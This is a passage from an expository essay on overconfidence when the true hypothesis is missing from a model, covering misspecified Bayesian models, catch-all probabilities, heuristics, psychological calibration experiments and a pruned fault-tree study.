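More tosses make Ruth's problem worse. Her odds are 1.5 raised to the power of the number of heads minus the number of tails. For a fair coin, this difference averages zero, but its typical size grows with the square root of the number of tosses, from around 10 after 100 tosses to around 100 after 10,000. A difference of 100 gives odds of about 4 × 10¹⁷ to 1, even though the *percentage* of heads gets closer to 50 as the tosses accumulate.

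If many people in Ruth's position each tossed a fair coin 100 times, 27% of them would end up more than 99% sure of one trick coin or the other. That share would rise to 91% after 10,000 tosses and 99% after a million. Half of these people would be sure of the 60% coin and half of the 40% coin, purely by chance. If Ruth tossed long enough, she would be nearly certain of one false hypothesis for a long time and then switch to the other, because the difference between the number of heads and tails keeps returning to zero.

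Statisticians call a list of candidates misspecified if it lacks the true one. *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect* (Berk, 1966) shows that, under certain conditions, belief ends up confined to a particular set of candidates as data accumulate. If the list includes the truth, this set has one member, and belief settles on it. Otherwise the set may have several members, and Berk gives an example in which belief never settles on any one of them.

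Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, proved a modern version, in which belief concentrates near the candidates closest to the truth, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For a coin, this is the average, per toss, of the logarithm of the outcome's true probability minus the logarithm of the probability the candidate gave it. Ruth's two trick coins are equally far from a fair one, so she wavers between them forever. If they had instead landed heads 40% and 70% of the time, the 40% coin would be closer to the truth. Fifty heads in 100 tosses would then give odds of about 800 to 1 in its favour, and with more tosses she would settle on it permanently.

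The 40% coin is at least the better of the two at predicting a fair coin. But she would approach 100% certainty in the closest candidate whether it was nearly right or far off.

### Evolutionary trees, economies and brains

Biologists who reconstruct the family tree of a group of species from their DNA treat each possible tree as a statistical model. They have long noticed that Bayesian methods give some clearly wrong trees a probability close to 100%. Yang and Zhu (2018), in *Bayesian selection of misspecified models is overconfident*, trace this to comparisons between models that are nearly equally wrong. The method then assigns a high probability to one model and very low probabilities to the rest, and it becomes overconfident before it becomes reliable.

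Suppose Ruth's coins were slightly different, with one landing heads 40% of the time and the other 61%. The 40% coin is slightly closer to fair, so with enough tosses everyone would settle on it. But after 1,000 tosses about a quarter of people would be more than 99% sure of the 61% coin, and after 10,000 tosses about one in eight still would be. The better candidate's small advantage takes a long time to outweigh luck, and people become very sure well before it does. Biologists had met this problem earlier. The journal editorial *Introduction. Statistical and computational challenges in molecular phylogenetics and evolution* described a method whose confidence grew faster than its accuracy as data accumulated. It also mentioned a partial cure, changing the prior assumptions about the lengths of the evolutionary tree's branches.

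Real studies in other fields show the same instability. Oelrich, Ding and colleagues (2020), in *When are Bayesian model probabilities overconfident?*, re-examined a well-known model of the US economy by Frank Smets and Rafael Wouters, who had compared a base version with eight variants. One variant received a probability of 99%. Oelrich and colleagues created 1,000 alternative data sets by resampling blocks of the original data. In 35% of them, one version of the model had a probability above 99%, but which version it was varied among five. Smets and Wouters apparently did not give the 99% much weight either, since they used the base version for the rest of their article.

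The second case was a brain-scanning study of 25 people listening to speech. The question was which of three brain regions the sound signal enters first, and the published analysis gave one region a probability of 100%. When Oelrich and colleagues resampled the participants, a fair number of the samples supported a different region just as conclusively, and very few gave intermediate results.

To find out when this happens, they derived a formula for how much the log odds between two models vary from one data set to another. It covers linear regression models that assume the same amount of noise:

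variance of the log odds = *s*·*d*² + ½·*s*²·*f*

Here *d* is the distance between the two models' predictions when each model is as close to the truth as it can get, *f* measures the flexibility that the models don't share, and *s* is the true noise variance divided by the variance that the models assume. When the total is large, the evidence can look overwhelmingly in favor of one model in this sample and of its rival in the next.

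Two of the three quantities have counterparts in Ruth's example. If her two hypotheses had been that the coin lands heads 49% or 51% of the time, the same 55 heads would have given odds of only 1.5 to 1, because the hypotheses make almost the same predictions. If a careless assistant had written down every toss twice, the records would vary more than she assumed, and her odds would swing further. The third quantity, flexibility, has no counterpart because neither hypothesis has anything to adjust. Economic models, however, have many adjustable parts, and each model can fit the chance features of a sample in its own way.

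A small number of very different theories is the worst kind of list, and a continuous range is safer. If Ruth had treated every chance of heads from 0 to 100% as equally likely, 55 heads would have left her 95% sure that the figure was between 45% and 64%, a wide range that includes the truth. But she could do this only because she knew what to vary. Someone who allows for every possible chance of heads but assumes that each toss is independent of the last has still left out coins, or tossing machines, that produce runs.

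### Noticing that no hypothesis fits

Ruth could also check whether either of her hypotheses fits the data at all. Suppose she gets 5,030 heads in 10,000 tosses. The odds for the 60% coin are then about 37 billion to one. But that coin should give about 6,000 heads, with a standard deviation of 49, so the result is some 20 standard deviations below its prediction. The odds favour the 60% coin so strongly only because the 40% coin fits even worse. A plot of the result against the prediction would show the poor fit.

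This check needs a lot of data. A result of 55 heads in 100 tosses is only one standard deviation from the 60 that Ruth expects, so it gives her no reason for suspicion, even though she is already 98% sure of her hypothesis. The check is also separate from Bayes' rule, which only compares hypotheses with each other and does not measure how badly they all fit the data.

Ruth could instead react less to each toss. If she counted every toss as half a toss, she would end at odds of 7.6 to 1, or 88%. Working in Berk's framework, the economists Bervoets, Faure and Renou argue that a learner whose hypotheses are all false may benefit from departing from Bayes' rule. But halving the weight of the evidence only delays Ruth's mistake, and with enough tosses she would be as sure as before.

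### Must a Bayesian be certain of reaching the truth?

Before her first toss, Ruth is sure that enough tosses will show her which coin she has. Her certainty follows from her belief that the coin must be one of the two. More generally, a theorem says that if an endless stream of data would settle whether a hypothesis is true, a Bayesian must give probability 1 to the prediction that her confidence in it will approach 100% if it is true and zero if it is false.

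In *Bayesian Orgulity* ("orgulity" is an old word for pride), the philosopher Belot (2013) objects to this certainty even when no possibility is missing from the list. Imagine someone sees an endless string of zeros and ones, one digit at a time, and has to judge whether it eventually repeats itself. Every finite stretch is compatible with either answer. Suppose she is open-minded, meaning that whatever she has seen so far, further digits could still move her probability of repetition above or below 50%. Somebody could then show her a repeating pattern until she thought repetition more likely than not, break the pattern until she changed her mind, and carry on like this forever. Belot proves that strings with this effect are typical in a topological sense, yet she has to give probability zero to never reaching the truth.

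Dawid proved a similar result in 1982, in the paper with the forecaster who says "30%" every morning. He showed that Bayesian forecasters must be certain that they will be calibrated in the long run. Belot thinks a theory of rationality should not forbid people to doubt such things.

Cisewski and colleagues (2018), in *Standards for Modest Bayesian Credences*, reject Belot's measure of what is typical. They argue that his topological conditions defeat themselves, because they require extreme opinions about long-run frequencies. If a coin is fair, the share of heads will approach one half with probability 1, but the sequences in which it does so are topologically exceptional. A person who refused to be certain of anything topologically exceptional therefore couldn't believe that a coin is fair. Nielsen and Stewart, in *Obligation, Permission, and Bayesian Orgulity*, accept the example but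 think it doesn't answer Belot's complaint. They read him as objecting that Bayesians aren't allowed to be modest even when they want to be, not as asking for modesty to be compulsory.

Elga (2015), in *Bayesian humility*, answers that complaint by giving up countable additivity, the axiom that the probability of an infinite list of exclusive possibilities is the sum of their separate probabilities. Bruno de Finetti disliked this axiom because it rules out a fair lottery with one ticket for every whole number. The tickets' chances must add up to 1, but infinitely many equal chances add up to either zero or infinity. Dropping the axiom allows such a lottery, and Elga shows that it also allows a Bayesian to be less than certain of reaching the truth.

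His reply works as a defence of Bayesian theory, but it requires giving up an axiom that many mathematicians would be sorry to lose. It is less useful to anyone with an incomplete model, because it permits self-doubt without specifying how much is appropriate. The dispute is also about what happens after infinitely many observations, whereas Ruth got into trouble after a hundred.

### The best of a bad lot

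In *Laws and Symmetry* (1989), the philosopher Bas van Fraassen argued that scientists face Ruth's predicament. They often believe a theory because it explains the evidence better than its rivals do. But they can compare only the theories that somebody has proposed, and the best of those may be the best of a bad lot. To conclude that the best available explanation is probably true, they must also assume that the truth is probably among the theories they have considered. Comparing those theories with one another cannot establish this. Historians of science have since looked for actual cases of alternatives that nobody had thought of.

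Van Fraassen considered the objection that people have to choose some theory, so they may as well believe the best one. He replied that being forced to choose doesn't make a poor option a good one. If Ruth has to bet on one of the trick coins, she should bet on the 60% coin, but that is no reason to be 98% sure of it.

Peter Lipton's *Is the Best Good Enough?* (1993) gives a stronger answer. Van Fraassen seems to allow that scientists are good at ranking the theories they have. Lipton points out that they rank theories using background theories, about instruments for instance, and that the rankings would be unreliable unless those background theories were at least roughly true. So in the past, scientists must fairly often have had the truth, or something near it, among the theories they considered. This makes it hard to trust scientists' rankings while distrusting science as a whole. The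 argument is much less reassuring about a new field, where the background theories are themselves in doubt.

A catch-all makes any list complete, but its cost becomes clear as soon as evidence arrives.

### Reserving probability for what is missing

The philosopher and physicist Abner Shimony proposed in 1970 that scientists divide their probability among the hypotheses that somebody has seriously put forward and a catch-all. Sterkenburg and de Heide (2021), in *On the Truth-Convergence of Open-Minded Bayesianism*, trace the history of this idea and set out the mathematics. If *τ* is the prior probability of the catch-all, the probability of a listed hypothesis *H* after evidence *E* is

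P(*H* given *E*) = P(*H*)·P(*E* given *H*) ÷ [*S* + *τ*·*x*]

where *S* is the sum, over all the listed hypotheses, of each one's prior times the probability it gives to the evidence. The difficulty is *x*, the probability of the evidence if the catch-all is true.

Suppose Ruth had kept 10% for "something else". That includes an ordinary coin, which makes her exact sequence of heads and tails about as probable as the 60% coin does. It also includes a two-headed coin, which could not have produced the sequence, and a machine set to produce exactly that sequence, which would certainly have produced it. *x* is an average over these and all the other possibilities, and she can't calculate it without deciding how to divide the 10% among them, including the ones she has never thought of.

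Her updated probability for "something else" depends heavily on how probable the evidence is under that hypothesis. If the evidence is a hundredth as probable under "something else" as under her listed hypotheses taken together, her 10% falls to 0.1%. If it is equally probable, the 10% does not change. If it is a hundred times as probable, the 10% rises to 92%. The former physicist who kept 80% for unspecified theories has the same problem, because no experiment can change his 80% until he says something about what those theories predict. For the same reason, a person using the formula with a fallback probability can choose a starting value for the chance that the model applies but has no definite rule for revising it.

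Wenmackers and Romeijn (2016), in *New Theory about Old Evidence*, tried to allow for new hypotheses without assuming a value for *x*. Their approach, open-minded Bayesianism, has several versions. The "vocal" version carries *τ* and *x* through every calculation as symbols without values, so all the results contain unknowns. The "silent" version drops the catch-all and treats every probability as conditional on the current list. When somebody proposes a new hypothesis, the reasoner gives it whatever probability seems right and scales the others down in proportion. Ruth, who gives the 60% coin a probability of 98%, might hear of the ordinary coin and give it 50%, which would lower the 60% coin to 49%. She might equally give the ordinary coin 5%, which would leave the 60% coin at 93%. Wenmackers and Romeijn worry that with so much freedom the old evidence may have no influence.

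Their "hybrid" version limits this freedom. The catch-all has a prior from the start, and every new hypothesis must take its prior from that reserve. The reasoner then works out how well the new hypothesis would have predicted the old evidence. If Ruth had started with 30% on each trick coin and 40% in reserve, she could give 30 of the 40 points to the ordinary coin. The 100 tosses would bring the probability of the 60% coin to 49%, conditional on the coin being one of the three named. The remaining ten points would stay in reserve for the next hypothesis.

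Sterkenburg and de Heide found a drawback of open-minded Bayesianism that Wenmackers and Romeijn had not examined. If a standard Bayesian's list of hypotheses includes the true one, her forecasts will approach the true probabilities. The open-minded versions guarantee this only if new hypotheses eventually stop arriving. Otherwise, forecasts may not approach the true probabilities, even for someone who already has the true hypothesis.

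Suppose a coin lands heads 90% of the time. People repeatedly propose new theories on which the next toss is sure to be tails, and a silent Bayesian gives each one a probability of 15%. Her forecast for tails then keeps returning to at least 15%, although the true figure is 10%. New theories that fit past data too well are a particular danger. After ten tosses with nine heads, a theory designed to give exactly that sequence a probability of 1 will have a posterior probability above 10% even if its prior is only 1 in 200.

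An endless series of bad theories is an artificial case, and Sterkenburg and de Heide agree that real scientists would look for new hypotheses mainly when the old ones fit badly. They restore the guarantee by not letting old evidence favor a new hypothesis. Each new hypothesis gets a limited prior, and the reasoner treats it as having predicted the past exactly as well as she did, so only its later predictions can raise its probability. But this also denies a new theory any credit for explaining known facts, and physicists gave Einstein's theory of gravity much credit for explaining an oddity in Mercury's orbit that astronomers had known about for decades.

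The economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø (2013) reached a similar rule in *"Reverse Bayesianism"* by asking how people's choices between gambles should change when they become aware of a new possibility. Ordinary Bayesian learning rules out possibilities and shares their probability among the ones that remain. In Karni and Vierø's theory, a new possibility takes probability from the old ones but leaves the ratios between them unchanged. The driver whose car will not start had 85% on the starter motor, 10% on the battery and 5% on the tank. If she hears about immobilisers and gives that explanation 40%, the others drop to 51%, 6% and 3%.

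The rule seems right for the immobiliser but questionable for the frost. A driver who realises for the first time that cold weakens batteries ought to shift probability from the starter motor to the battery, which changes the ratio between them. A defender of the rule could answer that the driver has learned a fact about batteries as well as become aware of a new possibility, and that ordinary updating deals with the fact. But people often do both at once, so it is hard to say when the rule applies. The rule also doesn't determine how much probability the new possibility should get, and the driver chose the 40% herself.

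A later paper by Karni and Vierø (2017) models people who anticipate discoveries they can't yet describe. Someone's sense of how much they are missing may shrink or grow with each discovery. This seems realistic, but it means that the theory places few limits on what a person should expect. All these accounts begin once a new hypothesis has arrived. Sterkenburg and de Heide stress that their own work doesn't cover how people think of hypotheses or when they should look for them.

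### When a model predicts better by leaving things out

So far, missing hypotheses have only done harm. The psychologists Gerd Gigerenzer and Henry Brighton (2009), in *Homo Heuristicus*, argue that leaving things out often improves predictions. Their argument uses a standard result in statistics:

expected squared error = bias² + variance + noise

Bias is how far a method's average estimate, taken over all possible samples, is from the truth. Variance is how much the estimates differ from sample to sample. Noise is the variation in the data that no method could predict. A model that omits real causes usually has more bias than a fuller model. But the fuller model has more quantities to estimate from the same data, so it usually has more variance, and its total error can be larger.

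Ignoring a true hypothesis can make estimates more accurate when there is little data. Suppose a coin lands heads 55% of the time. Tom ignores the possibility that it is uneven and always estimates 50%, so his squared error is always 0.05², or 0.0025. Priya uses the share of heads she has observed. Her estimate is unbiased, but after ten tosses its variance is 0.55 × 0.45 ÷ 10, or about 0.025, so her expected squared error is about ten times his. Their errors are about equal after 100 tosses, and after 1,000 hers is about a tenth of his.

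Gigerenzer and Brighton give similar examples from real data. When they fitted curves to small samples of London's daily temperatures, the most flexible curves passed closest to the sampled days but predicted the rest of the year less well than simpler ones. They also defend a rule of thumb called take-the-best. To guess which of two cities is larger, a person checks clues, such as whether a city is the national capital or has a major football team, starting with those that have been most reliable. The person chooses using the first clue that separates the two cities and ignores the rest. Across 20 such prediction problems, multiple regression, which weighs every clue, was right 77% of the time on the cases used to fit it, compared with 75% for take-the-best. On new cases, take-the-best was right 71% of the time and regression 68%. Take-the-best used 2.4 clues on average, while regression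 used 7.7.

However, ignoring information completely is rarely the best option. After 100 tosses of the 55% coin, an estimate halfway between Tom's and Priya's has about half the expected error of either. Paula Parpart, Matt Jones and Bradley Love found the same with take-the-best in *Heuristics as Bayesian inference under extreme priors* (2018). They built a range of models from take-the-best to ordinary regression. The models in between, which kept all the clues but gave the data less influence, predicted best in all their simulations. The main reason to prefer simple methods is therefore to avoid trusting small samples too much.

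It still gives a statistical reason to judge a model by how adequate it is for the question rather than by how much it includes. The same applies to hypotheses, because adding them freely lets in theories tailored to fit the past perfectly.

The trade-off doesn't justify Ruth's 98%. Tom's estimate is good after ten tosses, but he would be foolish to be 98% sure that the coin is fair. A person can leave things out when making a prediction and still allow for them when deciding how far to trust it. Someone who uses take-the-best on problems like those 20 can be about 71% sure of a typical answer, however many clues the rule ignores, because that is how often it has been right on new cases. That record already includes the effect of whatever the rule omits, as long as the next case resembles the earlier ones. Without such a record, or when conditions change, people again have to estimate how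 likely their model is to apply.

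## Laboratory tests of calibration and what they can show

Psychologists usually test calibration with quizzes. In some, people choose between two answers and say how sure they are. In others, people give ranges for unknown quantities, and they are much less well calibrated on these.

### Choices and ranges

In a choice test, a participant reads a question with two possible answers, such as whether Hyderabad or Islamabad has more people. She picks one and states how confident she is in it, from 50% to 100%. The scale starts at 50% because anyone who thinks her answer is probably wrong should switch to the other one.

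Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein (1977) studied the highest confidence ratings, using this format and several others. About a fifth of the answers that people called certain were wrong. Participants were willing to risk money on these answers, so their stated certainty was apparently sincere.

A range test, like the one about the length of the Nile, offers no answers to choose from. Moore and Healy cite several studies, including early work by Marc Alpert and Howard Raiffa, in which people's 90% ranges contained the true value less than half the time.

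Klayman, Soll and colleagues (1999), in *Overconfidence*, compared two-choice questions with questions that ask for a range, using methods designed to separate psychological effects from statistical ones that any imperfect judge would show. They found little general overconfidence on the two-choice questions but a great deal in the ranges people gave.

Part of the difference is arithmetic, because a 90% range combines two claims, as Dorst points out. Someone whose range for the Amazon's length runs from 1,000 to 5,000 miles is 95% sure that the river is at least 1,000 miles long and 95% sure that it is at most 5,000. Suppose claims that people make with 95% confidence are true only 75% of the time. The river cannot be both shorter than 1,000 miles and longer than 5,000, so the two 25% chances of error add up. The range then contains the true length only 50% of the time, 40 points less than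 the stated 90%, even though each claim was off by only 20 points.

Inconsistent widths also lower the hit rate, even when ranges have the right width on average. Suppose a person makes half her 90% ranges half as wide as they should be, and the rest one and a half times as wide. If her errors follow a bell curve, the narrow ranges contain the truth 59% of the time and the wide ones 99%, for an average of 79%. Jack Soll and Joshua Klayman (2004) found that such inconsistency explained some of the overconfidence in ranges. The main cause was that people's ranges were too narrow for the information they had, sometimes only 40% as wide as they needed to be. On the same bell-curve assumption, a 90% range shrunk to 40% of its proper width would contain the truth 49% of the time.

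An incomplete model could explain why the ranges are so narrow. A choice question lists every possible answer, whereas a range question leaves people to imagine how far off they might be. But people may also narrow their ranges because they want to say something useful. "Between 500 and 20,000 kilometres" is a safe answer about the length of the Nile, but few people would give it in conversation.

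### The hard–easy effect

How overconfident people look on a choice test depends on how hard the questions are. In 1977 Lichtenstein and Fischhoff reported that people were overconfident on sets of questions where they got fewer than about 75% right, and underconfident on sets where they got more. This pattern, called the hard–easy effect, also appears in perceptual tasks, such as detecting a small gap in a figure.

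People may look overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones because they don't adjust their confidence enough for difficulty. But Juslin, Winman and Olsson (2000) argue in *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research* that statistics alone could produce this pattern. One reason is that the confidence scale runs only from 50% to 100%, so someone who gets half the questions right cannot look underconfident, and someone who gets them all right cannot look overconfident.

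The way researchers calculate overconfidence also links it to difficulty. They subtract the percentage correct from the average confidence, and they use the same percentage to measure how hard the test was. Suppose four people are well calibrated: each is 75% confident and would get 75% right in the long run. By the luck of the questions, two get 80% right and two get 70%. The lucky pair seem to be 5 points underconfident on an easy test, and the unlucky pair 5 points overconfident on a hard one.

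Ido Erev, Thomas Wallsten and David Budescu (1994) drew attention to random error in confidence ratings. Suppose Leah has a 75% chance of being right on every question and correctly senses this, but writes down 65% half the time and 85% the other half. She is right 75% of the time at either rating, so she looks overconfident on the answers she marks 85% and underconfident on those she marks 65%, even though her average confidence is correct.

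On a harder test, where Leah is guessing and knows it, the errors in her confidence ratings can only be upwards because the scale starts at 50%. If she writes 50% half the time and 60% the other half, her average confidence is 55%, but she gets 50% right. Random error can therefore create a gap between average confidence and accuracy near the bottom of the scale. Elsewhere on the scale, it mostly makes high ratings look too high and low ones too low.

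Harvey (1997) objected that people who blame random error seem to use "overconfidence" for a different phenomenon from the one under dispute. The distinction matters because, as Leah's first test shows, a person can be wrong too often when she says "85%" without being too confident on average. The 1977 result about certainty may also partly reflect random error. Nobody can write more than 100%, so any slip that puts an answer in the top group must come from someone who was less than certain. The participants' willingness to bet suggests that slips don't fully explain the result.

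Juslin and colleagues fitted a model of such errors to almost 40,000 answers from their own laboratory, and it reproduced the calibration curve nearly perfectly. This is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would be, because they had adjusted the model to those same answers. But when they reviewed the published studies and corrected for the ends of the scale and the shared percentage, the hard–easy effect almost disappeared. Merkle then derived the mathematical conditions for the effect in *The disutility of the hard-easy effect in choice confidence* (2009) and concluded that judges of every type will show it in almost all cases. Finding the effect in an experiment therefore reveals little about how people think.

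### Tricky questions

Another challenge concerns the choice of questions. Gigerenzer, Hoffrage and Kleinbölting (1991), in *Probabilistic Mental Models*, assume that people who don't know which of two cities is larger judge by a single clue, much as in the take-the-best heuristic. At the time, when only one of two large West German cities had a team in the top football league, that city was the larger one in 91% of cases. A person who has learned this rate from experience will be about 91% confident and, on pairs drawn at random, right about 91% of the time.

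Quiz writers, however, like questions on which the usual clues fail. Gigerenzer and colleagues give the example of whether New York or Rome is farther north, which almost everyone gets wrong (the answer is Rome). Quiz writers seldom ask whether Berlin or Rome is farther north, because the usual clues give the right answer. If a quiz contains many questions on which the clues fail, people with sensible confidence will look overconfident.

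To test this, the researchers gave 80 students at the University of Konstanz two sets of questions. One had 50 general-knowledge questions from an earlier study, such as whether Buddha or Aristotle was born first. For the other, they drew 25 cities at random from the 65 in West Germany with more than 100,000 inhabitants and asked which was larger in each of the 300 possible pairs.

On the general-knowledge questions, average confidence was 66.7% and 52.9% of answers were correct, a typical result. On the city pairs, average confidence was 70.8% and 71.7% of answers were correct, so students were no longer overconfident on average. They were still somewhat overconfident when they said they were 100% sure, since only 91% of those answers were correct, compared with 72% on the general-knowledge questions. Random sampling therefore removed most, but not all, of the errors students made when they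 felt certain.

After every 50 questions, the students also estimated how many they had got right. On the general-knowledge questions, their confidence in individual answers implied a total of about 33, but they estimated about 25, and the true figure was 26. They evidently knew that quizzes tend to be tricky and allowed for it when estimating the total, but not when judging each answer. On the city pairs, where the questions were not tricky, they underestimated their score by about nine.

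This comes close to showing people reasoning from an incomplete model. When a student asked herself which city was larger, she thought about the cities and not about why somebody had chosen the question. Half of the students received a general warning that people tend to be overconfident, but their confidence was no lower.

In a second experiment with 97 new students, Gigerenzer and colleagues tested whether confidence ratings had been artificially high because the scale started at 50%. They let about half the students give ratings as low as zero. All but one of these students rarely went below 50%, and the group was not clearly less overconfident on the general-knowledge questions than the students using the original scale. This time, students were also overconfident on the random city pairs, by 2 to 4 points depending on the scale, compared with 14 to 16 points on the general-knowledge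 questions.

The psychologists Dale Griffin and Amos Tversky (1992) replied that the random city pairs were easier, so the missing overconfidence might be just the hard–easy effect. Gigerenzer and colleagues had tried to address this by picking 50 city questions that were as hard as the general-knowledge ones. Students were equally overconfident on both sets, and Gigerenzer's group took this as evidence that selection was responsible. But picking the questions that people got wrong makes a set both harder and less representative, so a critic could conclude that difficulty was responsible instead.

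The later review by Juslin and colleagues is better evidence. Across many studies, they found a difference in overconfidence between random and selected questions that difficulty could not explain. They concluded that, for general-knowledge questions, the idea that people process information in a biased way was "approaching the status of a dogma". Three years earlier, Harvey had written that some overconfidence remained even with representative questions. The two views are compatible if the remaining overconfidence is small, as it was in the second Konstanz experiment.

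Koriat (2018) warns that a random sample of questions can represent reality accurately and still mislead, because reality itself may be biased on the matter under study. In most pairs of cities, for instance, the more famous city is probably also the larger. A person who always trusts fame will do well on a random sample and may seem to judge her own knowledge well, even if she has no idea when fame is a poor guide. Selected questions are an unfair test of everyday calibration, but they can reveal whether people notice when their usual clues don't apply.

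### Reasonable people who look overconfident

Dorst also drew city pairs at random, this time from the 20 most populous cities in the United States, and asked 200 American residents which was larger. His results differed sharply from those in Konstanz:

| Questions | Average confidence | Correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (Gigerenzer and colleagues) | 66.7% | 52.9% | +13.8 |
| Random German cities (Gigerenzer and colleagues, first experiment) | 70.8% | 71.7% | −0.9 |
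| Random American cities (Dorst) | 79.8% | 68.0% | +11.8 |
| Dorst's harder questions | 75.1% | 45.2% | +29.9 |
| Dorst's easier questions | 84.7% | 92.1% | −7.4 |

He presents the 30-point gap first, but it applies only to questions that fewer than 75% of people answered correctly, and he could identify those only after people had answered. Sorting questions by how people did on them will always produce some gap. The 12-point gap on the whole test needs another explanation.

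A gap between confidence and accuracy doesn't always suggest that people were more confident than their evidence justified. Suppose Calvin is 80% sure of each of 50 answers, and 70% of them turn out to be right. An observer begins with a 37.5% probability that Calvin is substantially overconfident, meaning that his evidence supports an average confidence below 75%. If she knows nothing relevant that Calvin didn't, the result should raise that probability to 78%. But if she knows that the test was tricky in a way Calvin couldn't have foreseen, so that even well-judged opinions would be right 10 percentage points less often than usual, the same result should lower the probability from 37.5% to 22%.

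Dorst argues that the overall score on a test is often information of this kind. Calvin did not have it when he answered, and a low score may be partly bad luck. To test the effect of luck, Dorst simulated an expert who predicts the tosses of weighted coins. She knows exactly how likely each of her predictions is to be right, and she states that as her confidence. Over all the tests together she is perfectly calibrated, but she still shows a hard–easy effect. Her average confidence is 72.7% on tests where she happens to be right only 60% of the time, and 77% on tests where she is right 90% of the time.

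Luck alone does not explain the results of Dorst's participants. Their confidence tracked accuracy less closely than the perfect judge's would have at the same scores. Adding random errors to the judge's ratings improved the match but did not explain the low scores. Only 183 of eight million simulated tests of this kind had a score of 51.5% or less, while people scored 45.2% on the real hard questions.

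So Dorst added a further assumption, that a person's evidence on a subject can mislead her about many questions at once. He illustrates this with an urn that holds 60 two-headed coins and 40 two-tailed ones, from which somebody draws a coin and tosses it ten times. Before the draw, the right confidence in heads is 60% for every toss, but the coin will land heads either ten times or not at all. Questions about American cities may be linked in a similar way. San Jose has more inhabitants than Seattle but is less famous, and people who judge a city's size by its fame will make similar mistakes about other pairs.

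A simulation with this assumption fitted the data well, even when the simulated judge always drew the right conclusions from her evidence. Dorst thought of applying the assumption only after seeing the results, and he advises readers to treat the comparison with considerable caution. The simulation shows that reasonable people with misleading evidence could produce such gaps, but not that his participants were reasonable. He also admits that the link between calibration and rationality is harder to defend if two reasonable people can draw different conclusions from the same evidence.

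Even if Dorst is right about his participants, people who know that their evidence can mislead them about a whole subject should allow for it. In the earlier formula, this possibility is part of the chance that the model doesn't apply. People who did so would be overconfident on some subjects and underconfident on others, with no average gap across many subjects. One quiz on 20 cities cannot test this. The review by Juslin and colleagues comes closer because it covers many sets of questions, and it shows little sign of a general bias in choices between two answers.

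The narrow ranges are harder to explain away. Dorst suggests that his argument might extend to them, since two 95% claims, one about each end of the range, would produce a range that misses half the time if each were right only 75% of the time. But he takes the 75% from simulations of hard tests. On the random German city pairs, answers given with complete certainty were right 91% of the time. If the two claims behind a range were right that often, the range would miss about 18% of the time. Something else has to account for the remaining misses. One possibility is that people set their ranges too narrow, as Soll and Klayman found.

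The sampling dispute has influenced later experiments. Walters and colleagues, for example, drew questions at random when they studied people's awareness of missing evidence.

### Whether some people are always overconfident

If overconfidence were a personality trait, the same people would show it on every subject. In 2023 researchers tested this with 381 American baseball fans. Each fan predicted the winners of ten games, solved ten visual puzzles and guessed the weights of ten people from photographs. After each task, the fans estimated their own score, the average score and how widely scores varied.

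The researchers then measured how well a person's overconfidence on one task predicted their overconfidence on another, using a correlation, where 0 means not at all and 1 means perfectly. The average correlation was 0.12 for overestimating one's own score and 0.10 for ranking oneself too high compared with others. Only overprecision was consistent across tasks, at 0.68. About ten months later, 138 of the fans repeated the tasks, and the correlations between the two occasions ranged from 0.17 to 0.46. Answers to a questionnaire about open-minded thinking were more stable, at 0.71.

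People counted as overprecise if they thought the scores were more tightly bunched than they really were. The true spread on each task was the same for everyone, so the correlation for overprecision shows only that people who described a narrow spread on one task also did so on the others. On average, the fans overestimated the spread.

To see whether people have a general level of certainty, the researchers asked another 242 participants to identify objects in blurred images and estimate their own score. The participants then expressed their certainty about that estimate in four ways: a rating from 1 to 7, a bet of up to a dollar, a 90% range and a probability for each possible score. The average correlation between these measures was only 0.11. It was 0.46 in a simulation of people who had one consistent set of beliefs but reported it with as much noise as the real participants. Among 163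 basketball fans predicting a championship game, the average correlation was somewhat higher, at 0.20.

Other studies have found more consistency. Klayman and colleagues reported correlations of around 0.5 between people's overconfidence on different subjects. Binnendyk, Moore, Pennycook and colleagues (2024), a group that included researchers on both sides of the question, found fairly high correlations between tasks when people gave a probability for each answer. People may therefore each have a consistent way of using a particular kind of confidence scale without being overconfident in general.

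If gaps in knowledge cause overconfidence, a person's overconfidence should vary with the subject, because people know more about some subjects than others. The low correlations for overestimation are consistent with this, but short tests could also produce them. A score out of ten depends a good deal on luck, and the baseball fans predicted games no better than chance.

### What a gap cannot show

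The older explanation of overconfidence is that people favour evidence for the answer they have already chosen. Sieck (2007) remarks that direct evidence for this was scarce, perhaps partly because researchers had treated overconfidence itself as evidence for it. Researchers could easily make the same mistake by treating overconfidence as evidence of incomplete models. A calibration test records the same answer and the same confidence whether a person lacked a relevant fact, overlooked it or dismissed it. To find out which happened, researchers have to control what people know or bring the missing fact to their attention.

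## Experiments in which part of the picture is missing

If people ignore what they are missing when they judge how confident to be, hiding something relevant from them should leave them about as sure as before. Psychologists have tested this by hiding causes, arguments and facts, and by asking people to explain what they think they understand.

### A diagram with branches cut off

A fault tree is a diagram that breaks a failure down into its possible causes, with a branch for each. Engineers use fault trees to estimate the risk of nuclear accidents, and they have sometimes left out important branches. In *Facts vs. Fears*, Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980) describe a 1978 experiment in which they deliberately removed branches.

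Their tree showed why a car might fail to start. The full version had six branches (battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, engine and mischief) and a seventh for "all other problems". Ninety-three students used this version to estimate how many out of every 100 starting failures each branch caused. Another 29 students saw a pruned tree without the starting system, ignition and mischief branches. Their instructions said that the tree had a branch for other problems because the categories probably did not cover all possibilities.

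Students with the full tree put 39% of failures under the three branches missing from the pruned tree, and 8% under "all other problems". Students with the pruned tree should therefore have put about 47% under "all other problems", but they put 14% there.

| Branch | Students, full tree | Students, pruned tree | Mechanics, full tree | Mechanics, pruned tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battery | 26% | 43% | 41% | 48% |
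| Fuel system | 19% | 31% | 10% | 23% |
| Engine | 8% | 12% | 5% | 7% |
| Starting system | 20% | – | 11% | – |
| Ignition system | 14% | – | 25% | – |
| Mischief | 5% | – | 3% | – |
| All other problems | 8% | 14% | 6% | 22% |

Students with the pruned tree assigned the missing 33 points to the causes still listed. If a car wouldn't start, a student with the full tree would be about 26% sure that the battery was to blame, while a student with the pruned tree would be about 43% sure.

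Another 26 students saw a tree without the battery, fuel and engine branches, which the full-tree group blamed for more than half of all failures. They put 23% of failures under "all other problems", when they should have put 61%. A second study gave the same results. In that study, people who saw a pruned tree also thought that cars failed to start less often.

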